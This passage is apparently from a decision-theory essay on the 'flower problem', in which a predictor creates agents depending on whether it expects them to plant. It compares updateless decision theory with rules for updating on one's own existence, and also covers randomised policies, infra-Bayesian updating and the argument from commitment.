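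Preference is easy to confuse with welfare here because many models build up utility from things that happen during a life. Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* describes one way to model a series of choices, in which the agent gets some utility at each stage. A chess player may get a lot of utility from winning, but may also prefer one winning game to another because it was more interesting to play. Under this model, an agent in the flower problem that never exists goes through no stages, so its total utility seems to be zero.

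However, that total depends on how we score the stages. If we add 1 to each stage of a life that has fifty of them, the life gains 50 and nonexistence gains nothing. We have seen that raising the value of existing without raising b can reverse the answer, so the zero point for a stage isn't a matter of convention. A total of zero for nonexistence makes sense only if the agent would be indifferent to adding a stage with a score of zero to its life, and also regards a life made up entirely of such stages as no better or worse than no life at all. An agent might not have these preferences.

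The reply works best for an agent that cares about more than itself, since it can rank two worlds by what happens in them and treat its own absence as one difference among others. The reply is less convincing for the agent in the worked case, whose utilities of 10 and 9 were meant to represent what the agent itself gets. That agent may prefer one outcome to another only when it is better off in it. If so, and if the objectors are right that nobody can be better or worse off for not existing, it has no preference between the certain life and the lottery. It needs a further preference about whether it exists, and its preferences between lives don't determine what that further preference should be.

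In a reply to the first commenter under *SUDT*, the post's author tries to find out by introspection whether such a preference exists. The author imagines being a mind that is mathematically possible but never physically runs, and whose choices still influence the real world, and is sure that they would not stop caring completely. This is some evidence that people's preferences extend to worlds they are absent from. But it is weak evidence about b, because a person in that position would presumably still care about how the real world turns out, and in the flower problem the policy affects only whether the agent is in the real world.

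The author also objects to introducing a value for nonexistence just to make a theory agree with one's intuitions about updating. Ordinary updating involves no such quantity, so "it seems very odd to suddenly have this new number influencing my decisions". An agent that really has a preference about its own existence can accept this objection, because its b predates the question of updating. But someone who started with the 10 and the 9, and added b only to fill a gap in the formula, still has to explain why b should be below 7.75.

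## What happens when the agent updates on its own existence

In February 2014, Benja Fallenstein, who wrote *SUDT* and co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, worked out two ways for an agent to ignore outcomes in which it doesn't exist, and rejected both. An agent at the flower bed knows that it exists, so it may see no reason to weigh those outcomes. If it could ignore them, the backup utility would seem to drop out of the calculation, and the agent might avoid putting a value on nonexistence.

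### Three rules

The name *SUDT* stands for "simple updateless decision theory". The prior covers a set of possible worlds, and each world *w* settles every matter of chance in the problem but not what the agent does. The world and the policy π together determine the outcome, which has utility u(w, π). The agent picks the policy that maximises

$$V_{\text{SUDT}}(\pi) = \sum_w P(w)\,u(w,\pi).$$

The UDT formula used P(h | π), a probability that depends on the policy. SUDT gets the same results with fixed probabilities by letting the policy affect what happens in each world. In the worked case, a world specifies whether the predictor predicts the agent correctly and whether the predictor is willing to create an agent that it expects to leave the bed empty. The prior over these worlds is the same for both policies, but the agent's policy affects which worlds contain the agent.

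An agent that updates on its existence also needs to know which worlds it exists in. Let e(*w*, π) be 1 if the agent who makes the choice exists in world *w* under policy π, and 0 if it doesn't.

*Naive Bayesian decision theory* (NBDT) updates separately for each policy. To evaluate a policy, the agent discards the worlds in which it wouldn't exist if it had that policy, rescales the remaining probabilities, and calculates the expected utility:

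$$V_{\text{NBDT}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_w P(w)\,e(w,\pi)\,u(w,\pi)}{\sum_w P(w)\,e(w,\pi)}.$$

The denominator, 1 − q, is the agent's total chance of existing under the policy. This is a modest form of updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a rule that eliminates only the worlds where nobody makes the agent's observation, and it also defends stronger forms of updating. The paper distinguishes choosing by updated probabilities (*ex interim*) from choosing by the prior (*ex ante*).

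*Pseudo-Bayesian decision theory* (PBDT) keeps the prior probabilities but counts every outcome without the agent as zero:

$$V_{\text{PBDT}}(\pi) = \sum_w P(w)\,e(w,\pi)\,u(w,\pi).$$

An NBDT agent treats worlds where it doesn't exist as impossible, while a PBDT agent treats them as possible but doesn't care what happens in them. Fallenstein defined NBDT only for problems with a single decision, such as the planting-flowers problem.

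### The button problem

Fallenstein tested the rules on a story in which Omega has kept the agent and some friends in suspension since 2014 and wakes them in 2100. By then, humanity has either survived and flourished or wiped itself out. Omega may hand the agent a box with a red button that harms whoever presses it and has no other effect. Omega hands over the box if humanity survived and Omega predicted that the agent would press the button, or if humanity died out and Omega predicted that the agent wouldn't. Otherwise, the agent still wakes at the same time but gets no button.

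In the version below, the agent loses 1 by pressing. Fallenstein originally used a gruesome punishment, but apologised when a reader found it distressing and agreed that a small loss would have made the point just as well. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, its survival is worth 1,000 and its extinction 0, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time.

The person in the story exists with or without the button, but the version who holds it and has to decide exists only if Omega hands it over. So e is 1 in the cases with a button and 0 in the others.

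| Humanity | Prediction | Probability | Policy: press | Policy: don't press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Survives | Wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Dies out | Right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Dies out | Wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

A SUDT agent uses every entry. Pressing is worth (0.495 × 999) + (0.005 × 1,000) − 0.005 = 499.5, and not pressing is worth 500. The difference is 0.5 because an agent whose policy is to press gets the button half the time and loses 1 when it does.

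A PBDT agent uses only the entries with a button. Pressing is now worth (0.495 × 999) − 0.005 = 494.5, and not pressing is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. An NBDT agent divides both totals by the chance of getting the button, which is 0.5 under either policy.

| Rule | Press | Don't press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDT | 499.5 | 500 | Don't press |
| NBDT | 989 | 10 | Press |
| PBDT | 494.5 | 5 | Press |

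NBDT and PBDT both favour pressing. An agent that followed either rule would still press if doing so lowered its utility by 979, which is almost as much as the survival of humanity is worth.

### Why pressing saves nobody

When the agent wakes up, humanity's fate is already settled, and nothing in the story made that fate depend on the agent's policy. Imagine 200 agents that would press the button and 200 that wouldn't. In each group, humanity survives in 100 cases and goes extinct in the other 100. Among the agents that would press, Omega gives the button to 99 in surviving worlds and 1 in an extinct world. Among the agents that wouldn't, Omega gives it to 1 in a surviving world and 99 in extinct worlds.

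If an agent has the button and presses it, it can therefore be 99% sure that humanity survived. If it doesn't press, it can be 99% sure that humanity died out. But its policy only affects which worlds it gets a button in, so pressing doesn't add any survivors to the 100.

The mistake is easier to see if humanity's prospects are worse. Suppose it has only a 10% chance of surviving. An agent with the policy of pressing gets the button with probability (0.1 × 0.99) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.108, of which 0.099 comes from cases where humanity survives. If the agent follows NBDT, it calculates a 92% chance of survival given that it presses and about a 0.1% chance given that it doesn't. It would think it could save a species that is probably doomed, at a loss of 1, by pressing a button that isn't connected to anything. Fallenstein called this delusion "anthropic superpowers", where *anthropic* refers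 to reasoning from the fact that one exists to observe something.

Taking only one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't commit someone to pressing the button, even though in both problems the act is strong evidence that something good has already happened. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in the box *because* it expects one-boxing. If it is right 99% of the time, 99 out of 100 one-boxers find the million, and only 1 out of 100 two-boxers does. By contrast, agents that would press the button don't live in surviving worlds any more often than agents that wouldn't.

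The values for the worlds without a button, which NBDT and PBDT leave out, show where the error comes from. If the agent would press, these worlds contribute only 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, because it nearly always has a button when humanity survives. If it wouldn't press, they contribute 0.495 × 1,000 = 495. Adding them to PBDT's totals gives

$$\text{press: } 494.5 + 5 = 499.5, \qquad \text{don't press: } 5 + 495 = 500,$$

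which are SUDT's totals. Pressing had seemed to gain 489.5, but it had only moved most of the surviving worlds from the part of the table that PBDT ignores to the part that it counts.

NBDT goes wrong in a slightly different way. When it rescales the probabilities, it in effect assumes that the worlds without a button are as good on average as the worlds with one. It therefore values the worlds without a button at an average of 989 for an agent that would press, when the real average is 10, and at 10 for an agent that wouldn't, when the real average is 990.

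### Good beliefs and bad decisions

Updating can give an agent accurate beliefs and still lead it to a bad decision, even if its policy has no effect on whether it gets to decide. *SUDT* describes a case that Fallenstein credits to Psy-Kosh. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T. On tails, it asks only one person, picked at random. Humanity survives if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or if it lands tails and the one person chooses T. Otherwise, humanity dies out.

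Anyone who hears the question should conclude that the coin almost certainly landed heads. Tails was 999 times as likely beforehand, but on tails a given person had only a one in a million chance of hearing the question, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If everyone acts on those odds and expects the others to reason the same way, they all choose H. Humanity then survives only if the coin landed heads, which happens one time in 1,000. If they all had a policy of choosing T, humanity would survive 999 times in 1,000. *SUDT* concludes that updating gives the right beliefs here but that the updated probabilities shouldn't go into the expected utility calculation.

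Fallenstein's argument against updating on one's own existence relies on the idea of an *l-zombie* ("logical zombie"), a mind that is mathematically possible but never physically runs. A predictor can still work out its decisions and respond to them. Suppose a mind of a certain design always reasons "I am conscious, therefore I exist" and ignores the worlds in which it doesn't exist. The l-zombie version reasons in exactly the same way and reaches a false conclusion, and there is no way to let only the existing minds make the inference.

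The predictor in the worked case reads the agent's design before building it, so the argument applies directly. Some agents are designed to reason "I exist, so my chance of existing no longer matters, so I may as well save myself the digging". The predictor works out that they would leave the bed empty, so it doesn't build half of them. Whether these agents have made a mistake depends on how much they want to exist. If b is 8, leaving the bed empty is the better policy anyway, and the poor reasoning does no harm. The l-zombie argument shows only that the agent can't leave its nonexistence out of the calculation.

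### The three rules at the flower bed

NBDT and PBDT agents make different choices about whether to plant flowers. An NBDT agent compares the value of its life as a planter, 9, with the value of its life as a non-planter, 10, so it doesn't plant. A PBDT agent multiplies each value by the probability of having that life, which gives 8.1 for planting and 5 for not planting, so it plants.

The two rules differ only in whether the agent divides by its total chance of existing. If that chance is the same under every policy, dividing doesn't change which policy comes out best, so the rules agree. This is always true when the policy has no influence on whether the agent exists. It was also true in the button problem, where the policy determined *which* worlds had a button but the total chance of getting one was 0.5 either way. Planting, however, raises the total chance from 0.5 to 0.9, and dividing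 removes the benefit of that increase. The value of planting becomes 8.1/0.9 = 9 and the value of not planting becomes 5/0.5 = 10, so not planting comes out best.

An NBDT agent would therefore leave the bed empty no matter how unlikely that made its existence. If non-planters had a one in a million chance of existing, it would still prefer 10 for leaving the bed empty to 9 for planting. If the chance were exactly zero, as it is when a perfect predictor creates only agents that plant, the value of leaving the bed empty would be zero divided by zero, so the rule would give no answer.

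NBDT also doesn't really avoid the backup utility. Its totals are the same as a SUDT agent's with a backup utility of 9 for planters and 10 for non-planters. Those values suit an agent with a substitute that it values as much as itself, but the agent in the worked case has no substitute.

PBDT implicitly sets the backup utility to 0, so its answer depends on the zero point of the scale for the agent's life. Suppose we subtract 9 from the utility of each life, so that a planter's life is worth 0 and a non-planter's is worth 1. A SUDT agent whose backup utility was 0 must subtract 9 from that too, because the new numbers are meant to describe the same preferences. A PBDT agent has no backup utility to adjust, so it still counts nonexistence as 0.

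| Rule | Plant | Leave empty | Plant, after subtracting 9 | Leave empty, after subtracting 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUDT, with b = 0 at first | 8.1 | 5 | −0.9 | −4 |
| NBDT | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| PBDT | 8.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the PBDT agent changes its decision when it updates on its own existence. It planted flowers before, but now it leaves the bed empty, because that scores 0.5 and planting scores 0. The agent switches when b, the number subtracted, exceeds 7.75.

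In the button problem, a different zero point wouldn't have helped PBDT. Counting every world without a button as *b* instead of zero adds 0.5*b* to both of its totals and leaves the gap between them at 489.5. PBDT fails because it assigns the same value to worlds without a button whether or not humanity survives in them. In the worked case, there is only one kind of world without the agent, so a single number is enough to value it, and PBDT goes wrong only if that number shouldn't be zero.

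### Discarding fewer worlds

Fallenstein also considered a more cautious update, in which the agent would discard a world only if no available policy would have it exist there, instead of discarding different worlds for different policies.

This gives the right answer in the button problem. In each of the four kinds of world, the agent gets the button under at least one policy, so it has to keep all four, and its totals are the same as SUDT's. At the flower bed, the agent also exists in every world under at least one policy. If the predictor is willing to create agents that it expects to leave the bed empty, the agent exists under both policies. If the predictor is unwilling, the agent exists as a planter when the predictor is right and as a non-planter when the predictor is wrong. The agent can't discard any of these worlds, so it still needs a backup utility to choose.

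Fallenstein thought the idea ad hoc, partly because the result could depend on which actions are available. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega asks for the 100 dollars without mentioning the coin. If the agent can only pay or refuse, Omega never asks on heads, so the agent discards heads and refuses. Now suppose the agent can also tear up the money, and Omega also asks on heads if it predicts that the agent would do that. The agent then faces the question on heads under one of its possible policies, so it has to keep heads in the calculation. Paying is now worth 4,950 dollars and refusing is worth 0, so adding an option that the agent doesn't want to take has made it switch from refusing to paying.

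### Agents that don't care about worlds without them

Unlike NBDT, PBDT can be defended on the grounds that its zeros might describe what some agents really want. An agent that doesn't care about worlds it isn't in makes no mistake by ignoring them. The commenter under *SUDT* who proposed such an agent ranked every world without the agent below a good future for it and above a bad one.

Fallenstein accepted that an agent with such preferences should press the button. It wouldn't need PBDT for this, because SUDT gives the same answer once the utility function explicitly includes these preferences. But Fallenstein found the preferences bizarre and doubted that any reader had them. The agent in the button problem would have to be indifferent to the fate of humanity in any world where Omega didn't hand it a button. It couldn't even care about a version of itself that had been identical until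 five seconds earlier and then woke up without a button.

An agent could have a milder version of this attitude and care *less* about worlds where it doesn't get to choose. Suppose that in the button problem it multiplies the value of those worlds by 0.9. Pressing is then worth 494.5 + 4.5 = 499, and not pressing is worth 5 + 445.5 = 450.5, so it presses. Pressing loses only 1 and moves humanity's survival into the worlds where the agent holds the button, so the agent refuses only if it gives the other worlds more than about 99.9% of their full weight.

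The defence is more plausible for the agent at the flower bed, which cares only about its own life. The world without it contains no near-copy to neglect, and humanity's survival isn't at issue. But an agent with this attitude still needs a specific utility for nonexistence, and the commenter only ranks nonexistence somewhere between a good life and a bad one.

PBDT's defenders could instead say that the zeros are only a mathematical device for updating and don't represent preferences. Fallenstein objects that this introduces a new number that ordinary updating doesn't involve, and it also makes the choice of zero point matter. Fallenstein's example is an agent that Omega creates only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. Under PBDT, the agent presses if the resulting world has a utility above zero, so adding a constant to that world's utility can determine whether the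 agent ever exists.

Fallenstein knew of no way to update that did better on problems of this sort, and concluded that we should give up trying and use SUDT. However, a SUDT agent at the flower bed still needs a backup utility. Fallenstein admitted having intuitions about the utility of not existing, but only as part of what an agent values, and objected to PBDT for making that utility part of how an agent learns.

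## Finding the best policy when probabilities respond to it

So far the agent has chosen between two policies, planting and leaving the bed empty. It could also randomise, for instance by rolling a die and planting only on a six. In this problem, a randomised policy can be better than both of the others.

### Planting with probability p

Let p be the probability that the agent plants if it finds itself at the flower bed. A planter has p = 1 and a non-planter has p = 0. Suppose the chance of existing rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 as p goes from 0 to 1, so that it equals 0.5 + 0.4p. An agent that exists loses 1 with probability p, so its life is worth 10 − p on average. The payoff formula then gives

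$$V(p) = (0.5 + 0.4p)(10 - p) + (0.5 - 0.4p)\,b.$$

If b = 8, this comes to 9 + 0.3p − 0.4p². It is highest at p = 0.375, where it is about 9.056. The table shows what happens to 1,000 possible agents that all have the same p.

| p | Agents that exist | Agents that plant | Value of the policy (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 600 | 150 | 9.05 |
| 0.375 | 650 | 244 | 9.056 |
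| 0.5 | 700 | 350 | 9.05 |
| 0.75 | 800 | 600 | 9 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 8.9 |

Each extra agent gains 2, the difference between an ordinary life and nonexistence, and each agent that plants loses 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 brings four more agents into existence, a gain of 8, and about five agents plant, a loss of about 5. Raising p from 0.99 to 1 also adds four agents, but about 13 more agents plant, a loss of about 13. The same increase in p causes a larger loss from planting when p is higher because more agents exist to plant.

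A function is *affine* if its graph is a straight line, or a flat surface when it has several inputs. The chance of existing is affine in p, and so is the chance that an existing agent plants. But the agent loses utility from planting only if it both exists and plants, which has probability (0.5 + 0.4p) × p. This product is quadratic in p, so the graph of expected utility is a curve even though the graphs of the two probabilities are straight lines.

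*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, illustrates the same effect with a monster. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight the monster. If it fights, it gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability that the agent fights. The expected reward is 0.5 if the agent never fights and 0 if it always fights, but 0.5625 if it fights with probability 0.25.

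For other values of the backup utility b, the best p in the flower problem is 4.375 − 0.5b, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. The agent should always plant if b is 6.75 or less, never plant if b is 8.75 or more, and randomise in between. At b = 7.75, where the two original policies tie at 8.875, planting half the time is worth 8.975. Randomising can't add more than this 0.1 in the worked case, so an agent that can't randomise doesn't lose much.

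### What the predictor responds to

All of this assumes that the predictor responds to p and can't foresee what the agent will do. An agent that tosses a weighted coin beside the flower bed might satisfy this. If the agent's "coin" is a calculation built into its design, a predictor that reads the design could work out the result.

If the predictor can foresee how each agent's coin will land, agents whose coin will tell them to plant exist with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.5. At p = 0.375, 650 out of 1,000 agents still exist, but about 338 of them plant instead of 244, because the predictor favours those whose coin will tell them to plant. The value of the policy falls to 8.9625. The value of any mixed policy is now a weighted average of 8.9 for always planting and 9 for never planting, so no mixture can beat the better of the two.

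The predictor might also round, treating every agent with p above 0.5 as a planter. An agent that plants just over half the time would then have a 0.9 chance of existing and would avoid nearly half of the digging. With b = 8, its policy is worth almost 9.35, but no policy is best, because an agent with p above 0.5 can always do slightly better by moving p closer to 0.5, for example from 0.51 to 0.501. The original story allows any of these predictors, so a randomised policy has no definite value until we specify which one the story uses.

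### Learning to randomise

An agent could have trouble discovering the best mixture by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learning agents that face problems like Newcomb's and choose actions based on estimates of each action's value. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, which is one that only chooses actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy.

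An agent that already exists gets 1 more by leaving the bed empty, whatever its policy, so never planting is the only ratifiable policy in the flower problem. An agent that learned only from its rewards at the flower bed therefore couldn't settle on p = 0.375, or on planting every time if b = 0. In the monster game, the only ratifiable policy is to fight half the time. Fighting and playing safe are then equally good, but the agent gets 0.5, although another policy would give it 0.5625.

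Diffractor suggests that the agent start from a guess about its own policy and calculate how a slight change would affect its expected utility, including any effect on predictors. With b = 8, the slope of V is 0.3 − 0.8p, so an agent that expects never to plant should plant a little more, and one that expects always to plant should plant a little less. Repeated adjustments lead to a planting probability of 0.375.

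A cruder version of the agent uses no coin and instead estimates the slope once, then takes whichever action the slope favours. In the monster game, it fights if it predicts that it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If these predictions are accurate in the long run, they must stay close to one quarter. An agent that always predicted a lower figure, for example, would always fight, so its predictions would be wrong. A flower-bed agent like this would plant about 37.5% of the time over many repetitions. However, it benefits from randomising only if the predictor can't anticipate individual choices any better than the agent can.

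Making small adjustments to a policy can also stop short of the best one. In the earlier example with the red and green lights, the agent gets 10 if its answers to the two lights differ. If it starts by answering A half the time under each light, it gets 5 on average, and changing how it answers one light doesn't change that average. It has to change both together. This can't happen in the flower problem, because there is only one decision and the expected payoff has a single peak.

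### The infra-Bayesian update

The rules for updating on existence went wrong because they lost information about the possibilities they discarded. The update rule from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism keeps just enough of that information. Diffractor describes an agent that keeps two numbers alongside its expectations about the future: the probability λ of having reached its present situation, and the expected utility r that comes from not having reached it.

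The agent maximises λu + r, where u is the expected utility of what happens from here on. For an agent that finds itself at the flower bed, λ is its chance of existing, 1 − q, and r is q × b. With b = 8, a planter has λ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, and a non-planter has λ = 0.5 and r = 4. The total is 8.9 for the planter and 9 for the non-planter, the same as before the agent learned that it exists.

Unlike b, the quantity r already includes the probability of not existing. The backup utility is 8 under both policies, but r is five times as large for a non-planter as for a planter. The infra-Bayesian literature uses the letter *b* for what is called r here, so readers can easily multiply by the probability twice or forget to multiply by it at all.

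The two rejected rules leave out parts of this one. PBDT drops r and maximises λu, while NBDT drops both r and λ and maximises u. Keeping all the parts makes the rule *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the agent has no reason to want a different choice after the observation than it would have wanted before.

In ordinary problems, the agent can calculate λ and r without knowing what it will do in its present situation. It can't do this at the flower bed, because λ depends on what it will do next.

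### Why one environment isn't enough

In infra-Bayesianism, an *environment* specifies the probability of each observation given the earlier actions and observations. It can't respond directly to a policy. The agent is created before it acts, so a single environment must give planters and non-planters the same chance of existing. If that chance is 0.5, the backup utility cancels, as before, and leaving the bed empty is better by 0.5.

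A set of environments can represent probabilities that depend on the agent's policy, which a single environment can't. For example, the set could contain one environment in which the agent exists with probability 0.9, as a planter would, and another in which it exists with probability 0.5, as a non-planter would. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each policy by the environment in which that policy does worst, and that environment can differ between policies.

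By itself, though, this isn't enough to make the agent plant. With b = 0, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Environment for planters | Environment for non-planters | Plain worst case | Worst case without mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 8.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Leave empty | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If we compare the policies by their plain worst cases, leaving the bed empty beats planting by 5 to 4.5. The worst case for both is that the agent has only a non-planter's chance of existing, and planting then only adds the work of digging. But a planter in the non-planters' environment contradicts the story. If we exclude each environment that doesn't match the agent's actual policy, planting is worth 8.1 and leaving the bed empty is worth 5, the same values the UDT formula gives.

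A mismatch here means that the whole environment is set up for an agent with the other policy. This is different from an ordinary mistake by the predictor in the worked case, which sometimes fails to create a planter because it forecasts wrongly. The figure of 0.9 already allows for those mistakes.

### The Nirvana trick

The early work on infra-Bayesianism excludes mismatches with the "Nirvana trick". Each environment has a policy written into it, and an agent that ever acts against that policy goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite utility. An agent that plants in the non-planters' environment has a 0.5 chance of existing and reaching Nirvana, so its expected utility there is infinite. That can't be the worst case, so only the 8.1 remains. The same reasoning removes the 9 for an agent that leaves the bed empty in the planters' environment.

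The infinite reward is there only to make a planner that expects the worst ignore certain combinations, and no one thinks the agent will actually receive it. One can fairly object that we only get out what we put in, since we had to write 0.9 and 0.5 into the environments ourselves. The trick adds nothing to UDT for an agent that knows both figures.

The set of environments becomes more useful when the agent doesn't know how strongly the predictor responds. Suppose a planter's chance of existing could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, and the agent has no probabilities for the values in that range. With b = 0, the worst case for planting is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is still more than 5. If the chance could be as low as 0.55, the worst case is 4.95 and the agent should leave the bed empty. Ordinary UDT would need a prior over those values, but infra-Bayesianism doesn't if the agent is willing to judge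 policies by their worst case.

A large enough finite reward could also be used in the worked case. If the reward is M, planting in the non-planters' environment is worth 0.5M when b = 0. This exceeds 5 when M is above 10, so the agent then plants. To reproduce the exact value of 8.1, M must be at least 16.2.

### When the agent can't show that the prediction was wrong

A later version of the theory does not use infinite utilities. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats an action that conflicts with the policy in the environment as a logical contradiction. That branch ends there, and its probability is dropped from the calculation. The post measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, so a dropped branch adds no loss, just like the best possible outcome.

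At the flower bed, the best outcome is a life worth 10. With b = 0, planting in the non-planters' environment therefore scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is also what a real non-planter gets. The worst case is 5 for both policies, so the agent is indifferent.

Repeating the problem over several rounds breaks the tie if a contradiction in any round eliminates the whole sequence, including the losses already suffered. With two rounds, planting averages about 6.9 per round in the worst case, while leaving the bed empty still gets 5. Each round in the wrong environment halves the probability that no contradiction has occurred, so the value of planting approaches 8.1 as the number of rounds grows.

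*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* finds the same pattern in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega puts a million dollars in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take only that box. If Omega sometimes fills the box for agents that would take both, the theory identifies the right policy over many rounds but not from a single round.

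Repeating the game doesn't help the agent if the predictor is perfect. The agent in the theory learns to expect an empty box, takes both boxes, and gets 1,000 dollars in every round. It never sees a full box, so it never shows that it would have left the 1,000 dollars behind.

The flower problem has the same weakness if the predictor is perfect and creates only planters. The non-planters' environment then never contains the agent, so the policy of planting is never carried out there. It can't cause a contradiction or reach Nirvana, and its utility in that environment is 0. Both policies therefore have a worst case of 0, although planting actually gets 9.

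The post calls the missing condition *pseudocausality*. A problem lacks it if some inferior policy differs from the best policy only in situations that an agent following the inferior policy never encounters. Under a perfect predictor, non-planters differ from planters only in what they would do at the flower bed, and they never get there. In the worked case, non-planters get there half the time, so the condition holds. According to a theorem in the post, if a problem is pseudocausal, the smallest loss in the infra-Bayesian model converges to the smallest loss in the original problem as the agent gives more and more weight to future rounds.

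Perfect prediction is harmless when the agent makes a bad situation worse to stop it from arising, as when it refuses blackmail. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to give in, the blackmail arrives and the agent's refusal exposes the mistake. But a planter makes a *good* situation slightly worse to bring it about, and a wrong prediction that it won't plant keeps that situation from arising, so the agent has no chance to expose the mistake. One repair is to give the agent an arbitrarily small chance of reaching the flower bed even in the non-planters' environment. The Nirvana trick then works again, because an infinite reward for a mismatch rules the mismatch out however small that chance is.

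The appeal to repeated rounds also fits some versions of the problem better than others. An agent that exists but sometimes misses the flower bed can go through many rounds. But if nonexistence means the predictor never created the agent, it is unclear who takes part in the next round, or why a new agent should care about the average.

### The cost of comparing policies

An agent with one decision and two actions can easily compare every policy, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of decisions grows. Suppose that at each step an agent chooses between two actions and then makes one of two observations. Over five steps there are 31 situations in which it may have to act and about 2.1 billion deterministic policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 situations, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

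With |O| possible observations, |A| actions and n steps, there are roughly |O|<sup>n</sup> situations and |A| to the power of |O|<sup>n</sup> policies. If the world may respond to the agent's policy in any way, the agent can't safely skip any policy, because for each one there is a possible environment that rewards it and punishes all the others. Even describing how probabilities depend on policies then takes more numbers than there are policies, and UDT assumes that the prior already contains all these numbers.

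Diffractor proposes allowing only affine environments, where the probability of each observation changes linearly with the probability of each action, at a rate that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. The agent then needs only a list of how strongly each action in each situation influences what happens in every other situation. For two actions and two observations over ten steps, the list contains about four million numbers.

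Affineness also limits how much can depend on the agent's policy. With two actions and two possible observations, the influences of all situations on any one event can't add up to more than 1, because otherwise some policy would give the event a probability above 1 or below 0. Planting has an influence of 0.4 on whether the agent exists, so what the agent would do in other situations could have a total influence of at most 0.6 on its existence.

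Four million numbers is still a lot for ten steps, and the count grows with the square of the number of situations because any situation may influence any other. Diffractor therefore suggests that the agent stop tracking individual influences and estimate only how each action affects expected utility. For example, someone may have good reason to think that keeping secrets helps overall without knowing on which occasions it does. In the ten-step example, this requires about 2,000 numbers, ignoring constant factors.

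The agent at the flower bed could likewise use a single estimate in place of the change in its chance of existing, the utility it loses by planting, and the backup utility. If b = 0, the estimate is that planting improves its prospects by 3.1. Producing this estimate still requires knowing b, which the agent can't learn from experience because it has never experienced not existing.

A single estimate can also mislead, because expected utility isn't affine. With b = 8, an agent that expects never to plant estimates that a small increase in planting would help, with a slope of +0.3, while one that expects always to plant estimates that it would hurt, with a slope of −0.5. The agent therefore has to revise its estimate as its policy changes, and it may end up at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Diffractor accepts that risk to keep the problem manageable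 in size.

Even if ten steps require only 2,000 numbers, thirty steps require a million times as many. Diffractor thinks an agent could reduce the count much further by grouping similar situations, but Diffractor has no principled way to form the groups. The series was to have ten posts, with a full algorithm in the eighth, but its contents page lists only the first five.

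## Do the answers match intuitions about acting in advance?

With b = 0, planting is the better policy by 8.1 to 5. But an agent already standing at the flower bed knows that digging will lower its utility by 1 and bring no benefit, so it can seem that the agent should not dig. It can also seem that an agent ought to be the kind that the predictor creates. These intuitions may concern different questions, one about what to do at the flower bed and the other about what kind of agent to be.

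An agent that could commit before the prediction would ask which policy to commit to. An agent at the flower bed has to ask what to do, given that it exists. A well-wisher, such as a friend of the predictor, might ask which policy to hope the agent will have. The answer depends on how the well-wisher values the agent's absence. If they rank it as the agent does, they will hope for the policy with the higher prior value. If they only want existing agents to have good lives, and don't mind whether one more exists, they will hope the agent has a policy of not planting.

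| Question | b = 0 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy to commit to before the forecast | Plant, 8.1 to 5 | Leave empty, 9 to 8.9 |
| What to do at the flower bed, for an agent that updates | Leave empty, 10 to 9 | Leave empty, 10 to 9 |
| Which policy to hope for, if the agent's absence counts as b | Plant, 8.1 to 5 | Leave empty, 9 to 8.9 |
| Which policy to hope for, if only existing agents count | Leave empty, 10 to 9 | Leave empty, 10 to 9 |

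At b = 8 the answers agree, unless the agent can randomise and the predictor responds only to the probability that the agent plants. In that case, the best commitment is to plant with probability 0.375, but an agent that updates wouldn't keep to it.

At b = 0 they differ even if the agent doesn't randomise. Under UDT, the agent at the flower bed should do what it would have committed to in advance, and the dispute is over whether that is right.

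### The argument from commitment

Suppose the agent exists from the start, and the predictor decides whether to bring it to the garden. Missing the garden is worth 0, and the other numbers are those of the worked case. Before the forecast, the agent can compare 8.1 for planting with 5 for leaving the bed empty, and if it can commit itself in advance, it will commit to planting. If its decision theory would tell it to leave the bed empty on arrival, it has a reason to replace that theory now. A theory that its own followers would drop in advance looks defective, so it is better to follow one that recommends planting in the first place.

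*Updateless decision theory*, a reference article on LessWrong, calls this defect *dynamic inconsistency*. Causal and evidential decision theory both show it in counterfactual mugging, because agents who follow them refuse to pay when Omega asks but would see the value of agreeing if it asked beforehand. People who discount the future hyperbolically show a more familiar inconsistency when they plan to save money next month but then spend it.

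The argument works well for an agent that can bind itself, but it is less clear what follows for one that can't. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who defended standard decision theory in 2004, thought that a perfectly rational agent without this ability could still end in disaster, since some situations are bad for agents just because they can't bind themselves. On their view, a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only in such situations. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, showed that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it. If the defence holds, an updating agent that the predictor declines to create has had bad luck, but if Meacham is right, the loss counts against its decision theory.

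### When there is no earlier moment

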